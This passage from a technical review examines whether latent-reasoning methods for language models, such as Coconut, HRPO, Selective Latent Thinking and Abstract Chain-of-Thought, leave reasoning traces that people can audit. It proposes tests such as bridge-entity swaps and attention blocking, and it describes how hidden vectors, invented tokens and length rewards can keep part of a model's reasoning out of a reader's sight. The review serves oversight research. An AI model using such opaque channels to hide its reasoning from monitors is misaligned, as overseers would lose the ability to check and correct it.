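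It is harder to tell whether the model uses the thoughts. Its gain of 21 points over a model with no steps is some evidence that it does, but the two models were also trained differently. Learning to write "Stevie Wonder" beside the song title might improve the hidden states at that position even if the model ignored the thought afterwards. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that such a training effect accounted for most of Coconut's apparent benefit on logic problems. The results for Coconut and iCoT on the two-hop test are evidence against this explanation here, since both also learned from written steps and neither gained more than five points.

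It would help to run a removal test, which sets every state to zero while the trained model answers and counts how many correct answers it loses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports such a test on 500 graph-hopping problems, using models based on GPT-2. Coconut scored 98.0% with its continuous thoughts and 97.8% without them. A variant trained on a mixture of Coconut's stages fell from 96.0% to 91.8%, a statistically significant drop. The test can therefore detect a model that relies at least partly on its thoughts.

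Even if the model uses its thoughts, they may be incomplete. $T$ gets the name "Stevie Wonder" from hidden states near the top of the stack, so those states must already identify him. They remain available after $T$ writes the name. When the model processes "is", its attention can still reach the hidden states at the song title, layer by layer, and get the singer's identity from them. The model then has two routes to Lula, one through the readable thought and one that bypasses it.

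Ordinary models rely heavily on the second route because it is the only one they have. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the first hop to the last token of the prompt, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token in two other ways. At least one of the three methods detected relevant information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. A Thinking States model might depend less on this route, because the added state delivers the same information in much earlier layers. But the route is still available through attention, and a model that started out as an ordinary one has already learned to use it.

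Even when all of CODI's intermediate steps can be decoded, its answer may not depend on them alone. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained CODI on chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. On two- and three-step problems, they could decode every intermediate result from the continuous thoughts. However, the last input took a separate, nearly direct route to the answer, and the model combined it with the intermediate results late in its computation. These were synthetic calculations, but a two-hop question has a similar structure, with "mother" corresponding to the last input.

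### A bridge-swap experiment

The February preprint reports no experiment in which the researchers changed a bridge entity and checked how the answer changed. Such an experiment would be easy to run because the thoughts in Thinking States are text. A tester could type "Michael Jackson" instead of having to find a vector that stands for him, as continuous thoughts require.

The model would read as far as the song title and write "Stevie Wonder". The tester would replace this with "Michael Jackson", let $C$ compress the new name, and add the resulting state to the next chunk as usual. The model would then have to generate any later thoughts again, as it would with a written chain. If it uses the new name, it should answer "Katherine".

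The result could be scored as a follow rate:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(b'_i) = a'_i\big]$$

Here $b'_i$ is the substituted bridge entity, $\hat{y}_i(b'_i)$ is the model's answer after the swap, and $a'_i$ is the correct answer for the new entity. The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. $Q$ should contain only questions that the model normally gets right and for which it knows the substitute answer. If the model never learned who Michael Jackson's mother was, its failure to say "Katherine" is not evidence that it ignored the swap.

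An answer that is neither "Katherine" nor "Lula" would suggest that the swap disrupted the computation without redirecting it. The tester could measure that disruption by replacing "Stevie Wonder" with "the singer Stevie Wonder", which should not change the answer.

A second version of the experiment would test the hidden route by blocking attention from later tokens to the positions where the model read the song title. If the block raised the follow rate from, say, 50% to 90%, that would mean the thought can carry the answer but the hidden states often override it when nothing is blocked. If the model instead stopped giving sensible answers, the thought alone would not contain enough for the second hop. The words "the mother of" should stay visible, because the thought names only the singer and the model still needs to know which relative to find.

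*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, using an extended version of the ProsQA logic problems. One latent model can see the prompt when it writes its answer, while another has to answer from its latent computation. The first may pick up statistical patterns in the prompt while answering, and comparing the two helps to separate that from reasoning. A Thinking States model could be trained the same way, with the bridge passed on only as a thought. Its trace would then be complete for the first hop by design, and any loss of accuracy would show how much the ordinary version had relied on the hidden route.

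The latent method would need to match the follow rate that the same swap produces in a written chain. With 1,000 suitable questions, the margin of error would be at most about three percentage points, so the test could detect any difference that would matter to an auditor.

### The need for annotated steps

Training Thinking States requires a written reasoning step for every intermediate result and a position for each step. The first requirement is only a small disadvantage against chain-of-thought in these experiments, because the chain-of-thought model was also trained on given steps. But larger models can write useful chains without this training, whereas a Thinking States model has to learn when to think and what to write. MuSiQue would be a natural source of harder questions, since it includes the answer to every hop.

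Tirosh and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind depend on annotated reasoning, and they propose an alternative that doesn't. Their model, LIFT, feeds back its own ranked guesses for the next token together with the token it chose. The state is

$$s_{i+1} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{top}_k(o_i)/\tau\big)$$

where $o_i$ holds the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, $\text{top}_k$ keeps the 1,024 highest, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability is spread among them. During training, an existing language model supplies these states, so ordinary text is enough and all positions can still run in parallel.

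On a group of tasks covering reading comprehension, recall and multi-step reasoning, a 1-billion-parameter LIFT model scored 35.0. It scored 32.9 with the feedback switched off, so it does use the feedback. But an ordinary model with the same training compute scored 34.8, so the net gain on those tasks was small. LIFT's state is also less useful to an auditor than that of Thinking States. After the song title, it would list likely next words, such as "is" or "was", and need not mention Stevie Wonder.

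Amos and colleagues suggest another way to depend less on annotation. They would first train the model on thoughts that people supply, then use reinforcement learning so that it can find better ones. That might improve accuracy, but if the reward depends only on the answer, the thoughts could drift from plain English, just as written chains can.

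## What is lost when the trace is shortened, mixed with vectors or written in invented tokens?

These methods are about as accurate as written chain-of-thought on standard multi-hop benchmarks, but each makes the trace harder to audit. Selective Latent Thinking leaves out more than half of the words of the trace. Hybrid reasoning policy optimization (HRPO) writes a full trace but adds an unseen vector to every word the model reads back. Abstract Chain-of-Thought writes its trace in invented symbols that nobody can yet read. The accuracy results are also less certain than they look, because the differences are small and some important controls are missing.

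### Leaving out the predictable words

According to Xie and colleagues, some parts of a chain survive compression much better than others. Their method, Selective Latent Thinking (May 2026), therefore decides span by span what to keep in words. While the main model reasons, a small one-layer decoder drafts the next few tokens. A gate scores these tokens in order and accepts them until one falls below a threshold. A compressor then turns the accepted span, at most five tokens long, into a single vector, which goes into the main model in place of the words. If the gate accepts nothing, the main model writes its next token as usual.

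$$c_j = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_j + b, \qquad n = \max\{m \leq K : c_i > \tau \text{ for all } i \leq m\}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the small decoder's hidden state at the $j$-th drafted token, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, $c_j$ is the score, $\tau$ is the threshold, $K$ is the number of tokens drafted and $n$ is the number accepted.

The gate learns to accept a token when the small decoder's top prediction is among the main model's top three, and vice versa. It therefore measures how easily a small network can predict the next words, not how little they matter to the answer.

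In a last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts all the parts together with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 - 0.01\,T)$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens that the main model writes. A correct answer earns 0.52 after 48 written tokens and 0.82 after 18, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The reward encourages the model to hide words whenever it can do so without getting the answer wrong, and it gives no credit for a trace that a person can follow.

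On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way scored 34.8%, the same as with a written chain, but wrote an average of 18.27 tokens instead of 48.00. Before the reinforcement learning, it scored 33.8% with 19.95 tokens.

The count of 18.27 tokens leaves out the vectors. If the model followed the same chain and only hid parts of it, it needed at least six vectors to replace the missing 30 tokens, and each vector takes a full forward pass. Drafting and compressing also take time. On arithmetic, the measured speedup was smaller for this Llama than for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, because the added modules are large relative to a small model. The time saved on two-hop questions is therefore probably well below the 62% saving in tokens.

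The equal scores would be more informative if Xie and colleagues had reported a control that answers directly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, as they do for arithmetic. About half of the questions in that dataset compare two things. If the test questions had the same mix, a model that guessed between the two and got every other question wrong would score about 25%, so a score of 34.8% leaves little room for the chain to have made a difference. A chain that contributes little is easy to compress without lowering the score. Xie and colleagues also don't give the number of test questions or say whether the model received the supporting paragraphs.

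Compression did more harm where the chain clearly mattered. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the Llama scored an average of 2.8 points lower than with a written chain. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 15 points lower on GSM-Hard, a version of the grade-school problems with larger numbers.

### Which spans disappear

Xie and colleagues' only examples of the words the gate removes come from arithmetic. In these examples, the gate removes predictable phrases such as "She needs" and the start of a calculation, such as "20 \*", but keeps results such as 300 and 650 in writing. A reader would see most of the intermediate results but not the text that explains what they count.

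In a separate experiment, they applied the same compressor to written chains in two ways. When they compressed random spans of two to five tokens, the Qwen3 model's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they compressed only the text around the numbers, accuracy fell only to 51.8%. They conclude that the choice of spans is decisive. It probably matters a great deal, but the two versions also compressed the chains by different amounts. Random compression left about 30% of the chain's length, while keeping the numbers as text left about 80% on this set.

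The bridge entity is the closest equivalent to a number in a two-hop chain. In "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula", the gate would probably hide "The singer of", which repeats the question. "Stevie" is harder to predict, but "Wonder" is easy to predict after "Stevie", and so is the whole name when the second sentence repeats it. For a very well-known song, the gate might hide the name the first time too. Xie and colleagues claim that the gate can identify which parts of a multi-hop chain must stay in words, but the score of 34.8% doesn't establish this.

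A gate like this tends to keep uncertain steps visible, which is useful to an auditor, but it can hide confident mistakes. If the model is highly confident that Michael Jackson sang "Superstition", the small decoder may predict his name as easily as it would have predicted the right one.

The small decoder drafts every span as ordinary tokens before the compressor turns it into a vector. A developer could easily show what each vector replaced by saving these drafts and printing them beside the visible words. A tester could also swap the bridge entity in the draft, as in the experiment proposed for Thinking States. But the drafts might not stay in good English, because the last stage of training changes the decoder and compressor along with the model, and only tokens that the main model writes count against the reward. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that compression makes the intermediate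 reasoning less visible.

### Whether the vectors were needed

A trace can also be shortened while remaining entirely text. TokenSkip, one of the methods Xie and colleagues compare with theirs, trains a model to leave out uninformative words. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it averaged 73.47% accuracy on the four arithmetic sets with 40 tokens. Selective Latent Thinking averaged 72.73% with 33 tokens, and 73.50% with 34 tokens at a different gate threshold. At nearly the same accuracy, it therefore wrote about six fewer tokens than TokenSkip, not counting its vectors.

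Penalising length alone worked much less well. When Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Llama to write shorter chains, the average chain on GSM8K fell from 78 tokens to 29, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Selective Latent Thinking scored 46.5% on the same benchmark with 32 tokens. It therefore beat one kind of short written chain, but not the best kind. There is no such comparison for two-hop questions.

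Another arithmetic experiment bears on whether reasoning in vectors, which people can't read, improves accuracy. Xie and colleagues added a gate to a 1-billion-parameter Llama that already reasoned in vectors. At each step, the model could write one token or produce a vector that stood for two or three. Before reinforcement learning, 73.8% of its reasoning positions held vectors. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and let the gate change freely, that share fell to 16.9% and accuracy reached 77.32%. In another run, they penalised the model for writing too much. Vectors then held 66.8% of positions, and accuracy reached 77.07%.

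When rewarded only for accuracy, the model went back to reasoning in words, which suggests that vectors did not make its reasoning more accurate. Xie and colleagues explain that, in their design, a written step is always at least as expressive as the vector that stands for it, so the easiest way to gain accuracy is to stop compressing. The second run reached the same accuracy with about half as many reasoning steps, so vectors appear to save computation with little loss of accuracy on these problems.

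Compression can also damage a model's knowledge. The untrained Llama scored 46.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After training with Selective Latent Thinking on arithmetic, it scored 42.3%. With CoLaR, a method that compresses the whole chain at a uniform rate, it scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Xie and colleagues infer that the CoLaR model lost its general knowledge, but it may only have lost the ability to pick an option, since it still scored well above chance on two other tests. Either way, a latent model trained on arithmetic could fail a two-hop question because it no longer recalls who sang "Superstition".

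Other mixed methods also leave only some steps visible. Ramji and colleagues describe Token Assorted (2025) as combining ordinary text with latent tokens from a learned codebook, and HybridCoT (2026) as alternating between latent and written steps. Both aim to balance efficiency and interpretability. Even when half of a trace is text, a reader may be unable to audit the answer, because the one name that decides it may be in the latent half.

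### Readable words with a vector behind them

HRPO, the method introduced in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't leave out any words. The model samples a token at each reasoning step, as it would in an ordinary chain. What changes is the input for the next step, which blends the sampled token's embedding with a vector made from the model's other candidates:

$$u = a \odot w + \sqrt{1 - a^2} \odot q \odot v, \qquad a = \exp\big(-8\, r \odot \text{softplus}(\Lambda)\big)$$

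Here $u$ is the next input and $w$ is the embedding of the sampled token. The vector $v$ is a rescaled average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probability for each token. The gate $a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the embedding, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Two more gates, $r$ and $q$, also lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the sampled token. $\Lambda$ is learned, and softplus keeps its contribution positive.

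A gate of 0.95 might suggest that the vector makes up 5% of the input, but the weights don't add up to one. Their squares do, when $q$ is 1:

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = \sqrt{0.0975} \approx 0.31$$

The vector can therefore have up to about a third of the word's weight. The limit is 0.14 with a gate of 0.99, and 0.04 with a gate of 0.999. The researchers tried starting values for the gate from 0.95 to 0.999 so that the model would rely mostly on the word at first. The average weight available to the vector rose steadily during training.

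Suppose the model has written "The singer is" and gives "Stevie" a probability of 70% and "Michael" 20%. It writes "Stevie", but the next input also contains some of "Michael". A reader sees only the first name. (A developer could at least list the candidates, because $v$ comes entirely from the model's probabilities for ordinary tokens. That makes it easier to inspect than a raw hidden state.)

Mixing the sampled word with the averaged vector also keeps training stable. When only the vector was fed back, training on mathematics problems went well for the first few hundred steps and then collapsed. HRPO doesn't need written chains to learn from, because its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

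The main comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The GRPO model reasons in words alone, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the added vector. The PPO model also reasons in words alone, but was trained with an older form of reinforcement learning. All the models received three Wikipedia passages found by a search system and trained on HotpotQA and a set of mostly single-hop questions. The table gives exact match scores in percent.

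| Qwen2.5 model | Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO, words only | 25.6 | 24.2 | 18.4 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO, words only | 20.2 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 billion | HRPO, words and vector | 27.3 | 27.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 billion | PPO, words only | 30.4 | 29.3 | 24.0 |
| 3 billion | GRPO, words only | 30.8 | 30.3 | 27.2 |
| 3 billion | HRPO, words and vector | 31.6 | 31.8 | 29.6 |

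With the 3-billion-parameter model, the vector added 0.8 points on HotpotQA, 1.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.4 on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its gain is three more correct answers, 37 against 34. Even if HRPO got the same 34 right and three more, that would be weak evidence that the vector helps, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

HRPO's scores for the larger model are also its best on each dataset across several settings, including the temperature, which controls how evenly $v$ spreads over the candidate words. At the highest temperature, HRPO scored 30.6% on HotpotQA and 29.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, slightly below GRPO. If GRPO's scores weren't chosen in the same way, the comparison favours HRPO.

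The smaller model gained more from HRPO, which beat GRPO by 6 to 10 points, but GRPO did unusually badly with that model. HRPO's lead over PPO was 1.7 to 3.4 points. The added vector probably doesn't reduce accuracy and may raise it a little. HRPO is thus the strongest evidence so far that hidden information improves accuracy on standard multi-hop questions, though the gain is small.

### Whether HRPO remains interpretable

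The claim that models trained with HRPO "remain interpretable" is based on reading the tokens they sample. Some of the traces are easy to follow. Asked whether the director of *The People vs. Larry Flynt* or of *Manila in the Claws of Light* died first, the model names Miloš Forman and Lino Brocka, gives each a date of death and picks Brocka's film. The answer is right, but the trace dates Forman's death to 2012 and Brocka's to 1973, when they died in 2018 and 1991. A reader can find these errors, which is an advantage over Coconut, but can't tell whether the model compared the two false dates, which happen to be in the right order, or got the answer some other way.

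Other published traces are harder to follow. Some switch between English and Chinese partway through. In one mathematics problem, the model digresses into how to teach music but still reaches the correct answer. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that such traces are rare in ordinary reasoning models and more common after HRPO training. The paper treats this as a sign that the model can draw on more languages and kinds of token. But the traces are harder to audit because they are less readable than those produced after training on words alone.

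In two multi-hop examples that the model got wrong, it wrote the answer first. One question asks which party the Danish politician Johan Henrik Deuntzer belonged to before he joined the party known as the "Radical Left". The model answers "Social Democratic League" at once. It then explains in Chinese that the supplied text doesn't say whether he belonged to that party, so the question can't be answered. Words that come after an answer can't have produced it. (These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.)

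The claim therefore holds only in the sense that a person can read most of the words. HRPO's trace is incomplete by design, because every reasoning step also uses a vector that the text doesn't show. It is still unclear how much the words affect the answer, because the published analyses vary the gate's starting values and the temperature but don't edit the words or remove the vector from a trained model.

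The first test would set every gate to 1, leaving the model with words alone. If accuracy held up, a developer could train with the vector and then switch it off, leaving an ordinary chain-of-thought. If accuracy dropped, either the vector had carried something useful or the model had adapted to its presence during training. The second test would change the sampled name to "Michael Jackson" and run the model twice, once with the original vector and once with a vector made for the new name. If only the second run led to "Katherine", the hidden vector would be overriding the visible name.

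Mixing in vectors may also shorten the text. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a starting gate as low as 0.95, responses became much shorter during training, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The researchers suggest that the vectors held context that the model would otherwise have written down.

### Writing in invented tokens

Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Ramji et al., April 2026) goes further and replaces the whole written chain. Before its answer, the model writes up to 128 tokens drawn from a set of 64 new ones with names such as A, F and BA. Their embeddings start as random numbers, so the model has to learn how to use the tokens and when to write each one.

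Training starts with an attention bottleneck. Each example contains the question, a written chain, a string of invented tokens and the answer, in that order. The invented tokens can attend to the question and the written chain. The answer can attend to the question and the invented tokens, but not to the chain. For the "Superstition" question, the sentence naming Stevie Wonder would be visible while the model processes the invented tokens and hidden while it learns to write "Lula". Anything the answer gets from the chain must pass through the invented tokens' positions. Ramji and colleagues express this as

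$$I(C; Y \mid X, Z) \leq I(C; H_Z \mid X, Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, $C$ is the written chain, $Y$ the answer, $X$ the question, $Z$ the string of invented tokens and $H_Z$ the hidden states at their positions.

The second step is self-distillation, in which the model no longer sees the written chain. It produces a string of invented tokens from the question alone, with all other tokens blocked, and then trains on the question, its own string and the correct answer. This prepares it for real use, when no written chain will be available. Ramji and colleagues alternate between the bottleneck and self-distillation three times, using 600,000 examples in all.

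Reinforcement learning then trains the model further. For each question, the model produces several strings, each followed by an answer. A 20-billion-parameter language model scores the answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and training favours the strings and answers that score above the group's average. The scoring instructions cover only the answer, so nothing pushes the invented tokens towards meanings that people could learn.

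The table gives F1 scores on 500 HotpotQA questions, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Granite 4.0 Micro is a small model from IBM.

| Model | No chain | Written chain and RL | Invented tokens and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3 billion) | 37.4 (318) | 42.8 (704) | 42.6 (172) |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 (308) | 53.4 (683) | 53.8 (169) |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
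| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 (372) | 60.9 (797) | 62.1 (180) |

The invented tokens gave about the same F1 as the written chains with about a quarter of the tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model is much larger than most models in latent reasoning research. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in mode for long reasoning, so they compared the invented tokens with chains that they had trained the models to write.

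Ramji and colleagues don't report a sampling error, but we can put an upper limit on it. An average F1 of 0.588 varies most from question to question when every score is either 0 or 1. The margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.588 \times 0.412}{500}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points either way. The differences between the two kinds of trace range from 0.2 points in favour of written chains to 1.2 in favour of invented tokens, so none of them establishes a winner. The Qwen3-8B score itself varies between 57.9 and 58.8 in different parts of the paper, a larger spread than its 0.7-point lead. Still, similar results on four models make a large loss of accuracy unlikely.

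It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the invented tokens. The model without a chain had no reinforcement learning, which changes how a model answers as well as its trace. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7 with invented tokens, compared with 51.3 without a chain and 52.7 with iCoT, the method that deletes the chain step by step. Granite scored 36.2, slightly less than without a chain. Most of the improvement therefore came during reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and a model with no chain might have gained from it too. When Ramji and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without the earlier training, Qwen3-8B scored only 49.0. But this model still had to write invented tokens that it had never learned to use, so its score doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would help a model with no chain.

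Some reasoning in English may also remain. The token counts include the final response, and the model without a chain averages 331 tokens on questions that mostly need an answer of a few words, so it must be writing explanations. In a geometry example, the model with invented tokens also writes an explanation, mentioning Heron's formula and the triangle's area after its string of symbols and before giving the height. On a two-hop question, a similar response might name Stevie Wonder in plain English. The published examples cover mathematics and everyday requests but not HotpotQA, so they don't show how often that happens.

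### Shuffling and cutting the symbols

Ramji and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B's answers depend on its traces. They shuffled the invented tokens, or the lines of a written chain, and had the model answer from the result. In a second test, they stopped the trace early. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning.

| Trace | Written chain | Invented tokens |
|---|---|---|
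| Intact, in the cutting test | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| First 64 tokens | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| First 48 tokens | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| First 32 tokens | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| Intact, in the shuffling test | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| Shuffled | 47.6 | 49.2 |

The model evidently uses the invented tokens. Cutting the string to 32 tokens lowered its score by 6.2 points, and shuffling the tokens lowered it by 8.7. By contrast, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could remove nearly all of Coconut's thoughts on logic problems without changing the answers. HotpotQA scores also rose almost steadily as the number of different symbols increased from 1 to 64, then declined with larger vocabularies. If the model needed only extra positions in which to compute, repeating one symbol would have worked as well.

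Ramji and colleagues overstate how strongly the effect of shuffling shows that the symbols combine in a meaningful order. The model scored 49.2 with a shuffled string, below the 51.3 of the model trained without a chain. If shuffling only removed information, the score should have fallen to about 51.3. The further drop suggests that an unfamiliar string also disrupts the model, as stopping a written chain halfway can. A string taken from an unrelated question would be a better comparison, because it would have a normal order but the wrong content.

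The cutting test compares different proportions of the two traces. The first 32 tokens are a small part of a written chain hundreds of tokens long, but at least a quarter of a string limited to 128. The similar losses therefore don't show that the two kinds of trace spread their information in the same way.

### Why a visible code is not yet a readable one

A developer can print, store and count the invented tokens, but that does little to help a reader check the reasoning, as a mathematics example shows. One problem is to count the five-digit numbers that are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. A written chain splits them into 597 that end in 0 and 519 that end in 5, then adds these to get 1,116, so a reader can check both subtotals. The trace in invented tokens is a string of letters followed by 1,116, so a reader couldn't see a mistake in either subtotal.

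To read the string, a person would need to know what each symbol means, and that meaning would have to stay reasonably stable from one question to the next. A symbol's meaning might instead depend on its neighbours, its position or the topic. Ramji and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a few symbols very common and left others rare, much like words in natural language, and they take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful concepts. This is only weak evidence of meaning, since random typing also produces a few very common "words" and many rare ones. The frequencies also shifted considerably during training, so a dictionary compiled at one stage could be out of date at the next.

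The symbols may also contain only part of the information the model uses to answer. In the first round of training, the symbols were random, yet the model had to answer using information from their positions. That information could only be in the hidden states, because a random symbol contains nothing about the question. Later rounds train the model to choose its symbols, but it can still use the hidden states at those positions when it answers. The same symbol could therefore have a hidden state that encodes "Stevie Wonder" in one question and "Michael Jackson" in another.

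A string of symbols could in principle spell out a name. One choice among 64 carries six bits, and four such choices can distinguish nearly 17 million people. But nothing in the training requires the model to use the symbols this way. Ramji and colleagues suggest that they could offer a new way to monitor reasoning, which is a reasonable research proposal, but someone would first have to work out the code. (Some other methods that use discrete symbols train a decoder along with the code.)

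A good first test, which needs no dictionary of the symbols, would be to move a string of them from one question to another. The tester would take the symbols that the model writes for "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is" and insert them after the "Superstition" question, which differs only in the song. If the model answered "Katherine", the symbols would carry the singer's identity, and it would be worth looking for the ones that stand for Michael Jackson. If it still answered "Lula", the symbols might mark only the kind of steps to take, such as finding a person and then a relative. If so, an auditor with a perfect dictionary still couldn't tell which singer the model had identified.

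## Can continuous thoughts be read after training?

Researchers can read some continuous thoughts after training, at least in small models solving short arithmetic problems. Intermediate results often appear in them in recognisable form, more often when the model's answer is right. If this decoding were reliable, opacity would matter much less, because a developer could let a model reason in vectors and translate them only when someone needed to check. It is still far from reliable. The same results also appear in control models that have no continuous thoughts, and a model can hold a result without using it. None of the studies below decoded a bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder, from a continuous thought.

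### What each kind of test can show

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, is the simplest test. The tester passes a thought through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to write a word, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "Stevie" ranked near the top for the "Superstition" question, that would be good evidence that the thought contained the singer's name. The list can't show information that doesn't correspond to any word, or names and numbers that take several tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, had to let the token "5" stand for 0.5.

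A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one thing, such as the singer's name, from hidden states. It can detect information that doesn't correspond to any single word. But the tester has to know what to look for, and the probe may do some of the reasoning itself. If a thought contained only the song title, a probe with enough examples could learn which singer goes with which song, and would then predict the singer even though the model had never worked it out.

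Projection and probes show what a thought contains, while activation patching tests whether the thought affects the answer. The tester runs the model on the "Superstition" question and on the same question about "Thriller", then copies a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "Lula" to "Katherine", the copied state carried information that determines the answer, which could be the singer or only the song title. If the answer stays the same, the model may still be computing it through another route that the patch didn't change.

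Steering means pushing a thought in a chosen direction, such as one that favours a different answer. It can show that a thought can influence the answer, but not that it was doing so before the push, since a strong enough push almost anywhere in a model may disturb it.

### Searching backwards for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied vocabulary projection to the arithmetic models from their early-stopping tests, which combine Coconut or CODI with GPT-2 or Llama. They left out the logic problems, which the models could answer without their thoughts. For each thought, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens, then used a search program to check whether the lists together contained a complete known solution.

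In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The known solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut with GPT-2 answered 70, and its lists included these numbers:

| Latent position | Numbers from the solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 5, 8 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 70 |

The search works backwards from the answer. Making 70 requires 30 and 40, which the program finds at positions 1 and 4. Making 40 requires 5 and 8 at some earlier position, and both are at position 3. Making 30 requires 10 and 3, and both are at position 0. Every number comes before the result that depends on it, so the program counts the solution as found. It ignores addition and multiplication signs because they rarely appear in the lists.

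The program found a known solution in 93% of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. These figures treat the numbers in the question as given. When the program also had to find those numbers in the thoughts, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three. Those three models mostly store intermediate results, such as 30 and 40, rather than the numbers used to compute them.

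As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the same lists for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five random solutions to choose from, the program found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists are too short to contain every possible solution. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A solution to another problem usually involves numbers that aren't in the question and ends in a different answer, which makes it harder to find for reasons unrelated to the thoughts. A fairer comparison would use a wrong solution with Carmen's own numbers that still ended in 70.

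Longer solutions were harder to find. The success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones for Coconut with GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI with GPT-2. Some of these failures come from the search method. In one problem about crabs, the known solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model apparently added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared. The search therefore failed, although the reasoning was valid and the other numbers were visible.

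When the model's answer was wrong, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one problem, Bailey gets an allowance of $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The model answered 140, which is 100 plus 40. The right answer, 60, was also in its lists but ranked much lower. Someone reading the lists without knowing the answer would have seen both numbers and had to judge by rank which one the model was using.

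### Building a solution forwards

An auditor usually doesn't have a known solution to look for. The second algorithm, forward chaining, proposes steps from the thoughts alone and then tests them by altering the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran it on 460 problems in which every number was different and fit in one token.

In one of these problems, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the problem asks for the total number given out. In CODI with Llama, the highest-ranked number at position 2 was 17. The program treats 17 as the result of a step and searches for combinations of the available numbers that produce it. It finds two, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

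The program then changes one number in the question at a time, reruns the model, and checks whether the thought changes as each candidate predicts.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number in the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | not tested | 7 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | not tested | 16 |

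The first candidate passes all three of its tests, and the second passes only one. At later positions the program finds 22 + 17 = 39, which passes three tests, and 39 × 10 = 390, which passes two. It works back from the answer, 390, to join the steps into the same solution a person would write.

For Coconut with GPT-2, the program verified a solution for 93% of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when every step had to pass two, and 67% when every step had to pass all three. Requiring only one test is too lenient, because 5 + 22 − 10 would pass. Requiring all three may be too strict, since a model can store the right step and still miscalculate when the question is changed.

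The method worked much worse for Coconut with Llama, where the rate was up to 49 points lower. That model scored only a few points above one trained to answer directly, so its thoughts may contain little to find. CODI's rates were similar with GPT-2 and Llama.

Wrong answers were also harder to decode. For Coconut with GPT-2, the program verified a solution up to 62 percentage points less often when the answer was wrong. An auditor could therefore treat an answer with no verifiable steps as suspect. But auditors most need explanations for wrong answers, and the method is less likely to provide them.

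Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that neither algorithm shows that a model uses the steps the algorithm finds. Altering the question shows that 17 depends on 22 and 5, but doesn't show that 390 depends on 17. A study by Cywiński and colleagues provides some causal evidence. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe it, CODI with Llama stored the first two results of three-step problems in its third and fifth thoughts, and patching confirmed that the model needed them.

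They also caution that training on written solutions pushed the thoughts of Coconut and CODI towards the steps the decoder searches for. A model that learned to reason in vectors during its original training, without such solutions, might be much harder to read.

### The same results without continuous thoughts

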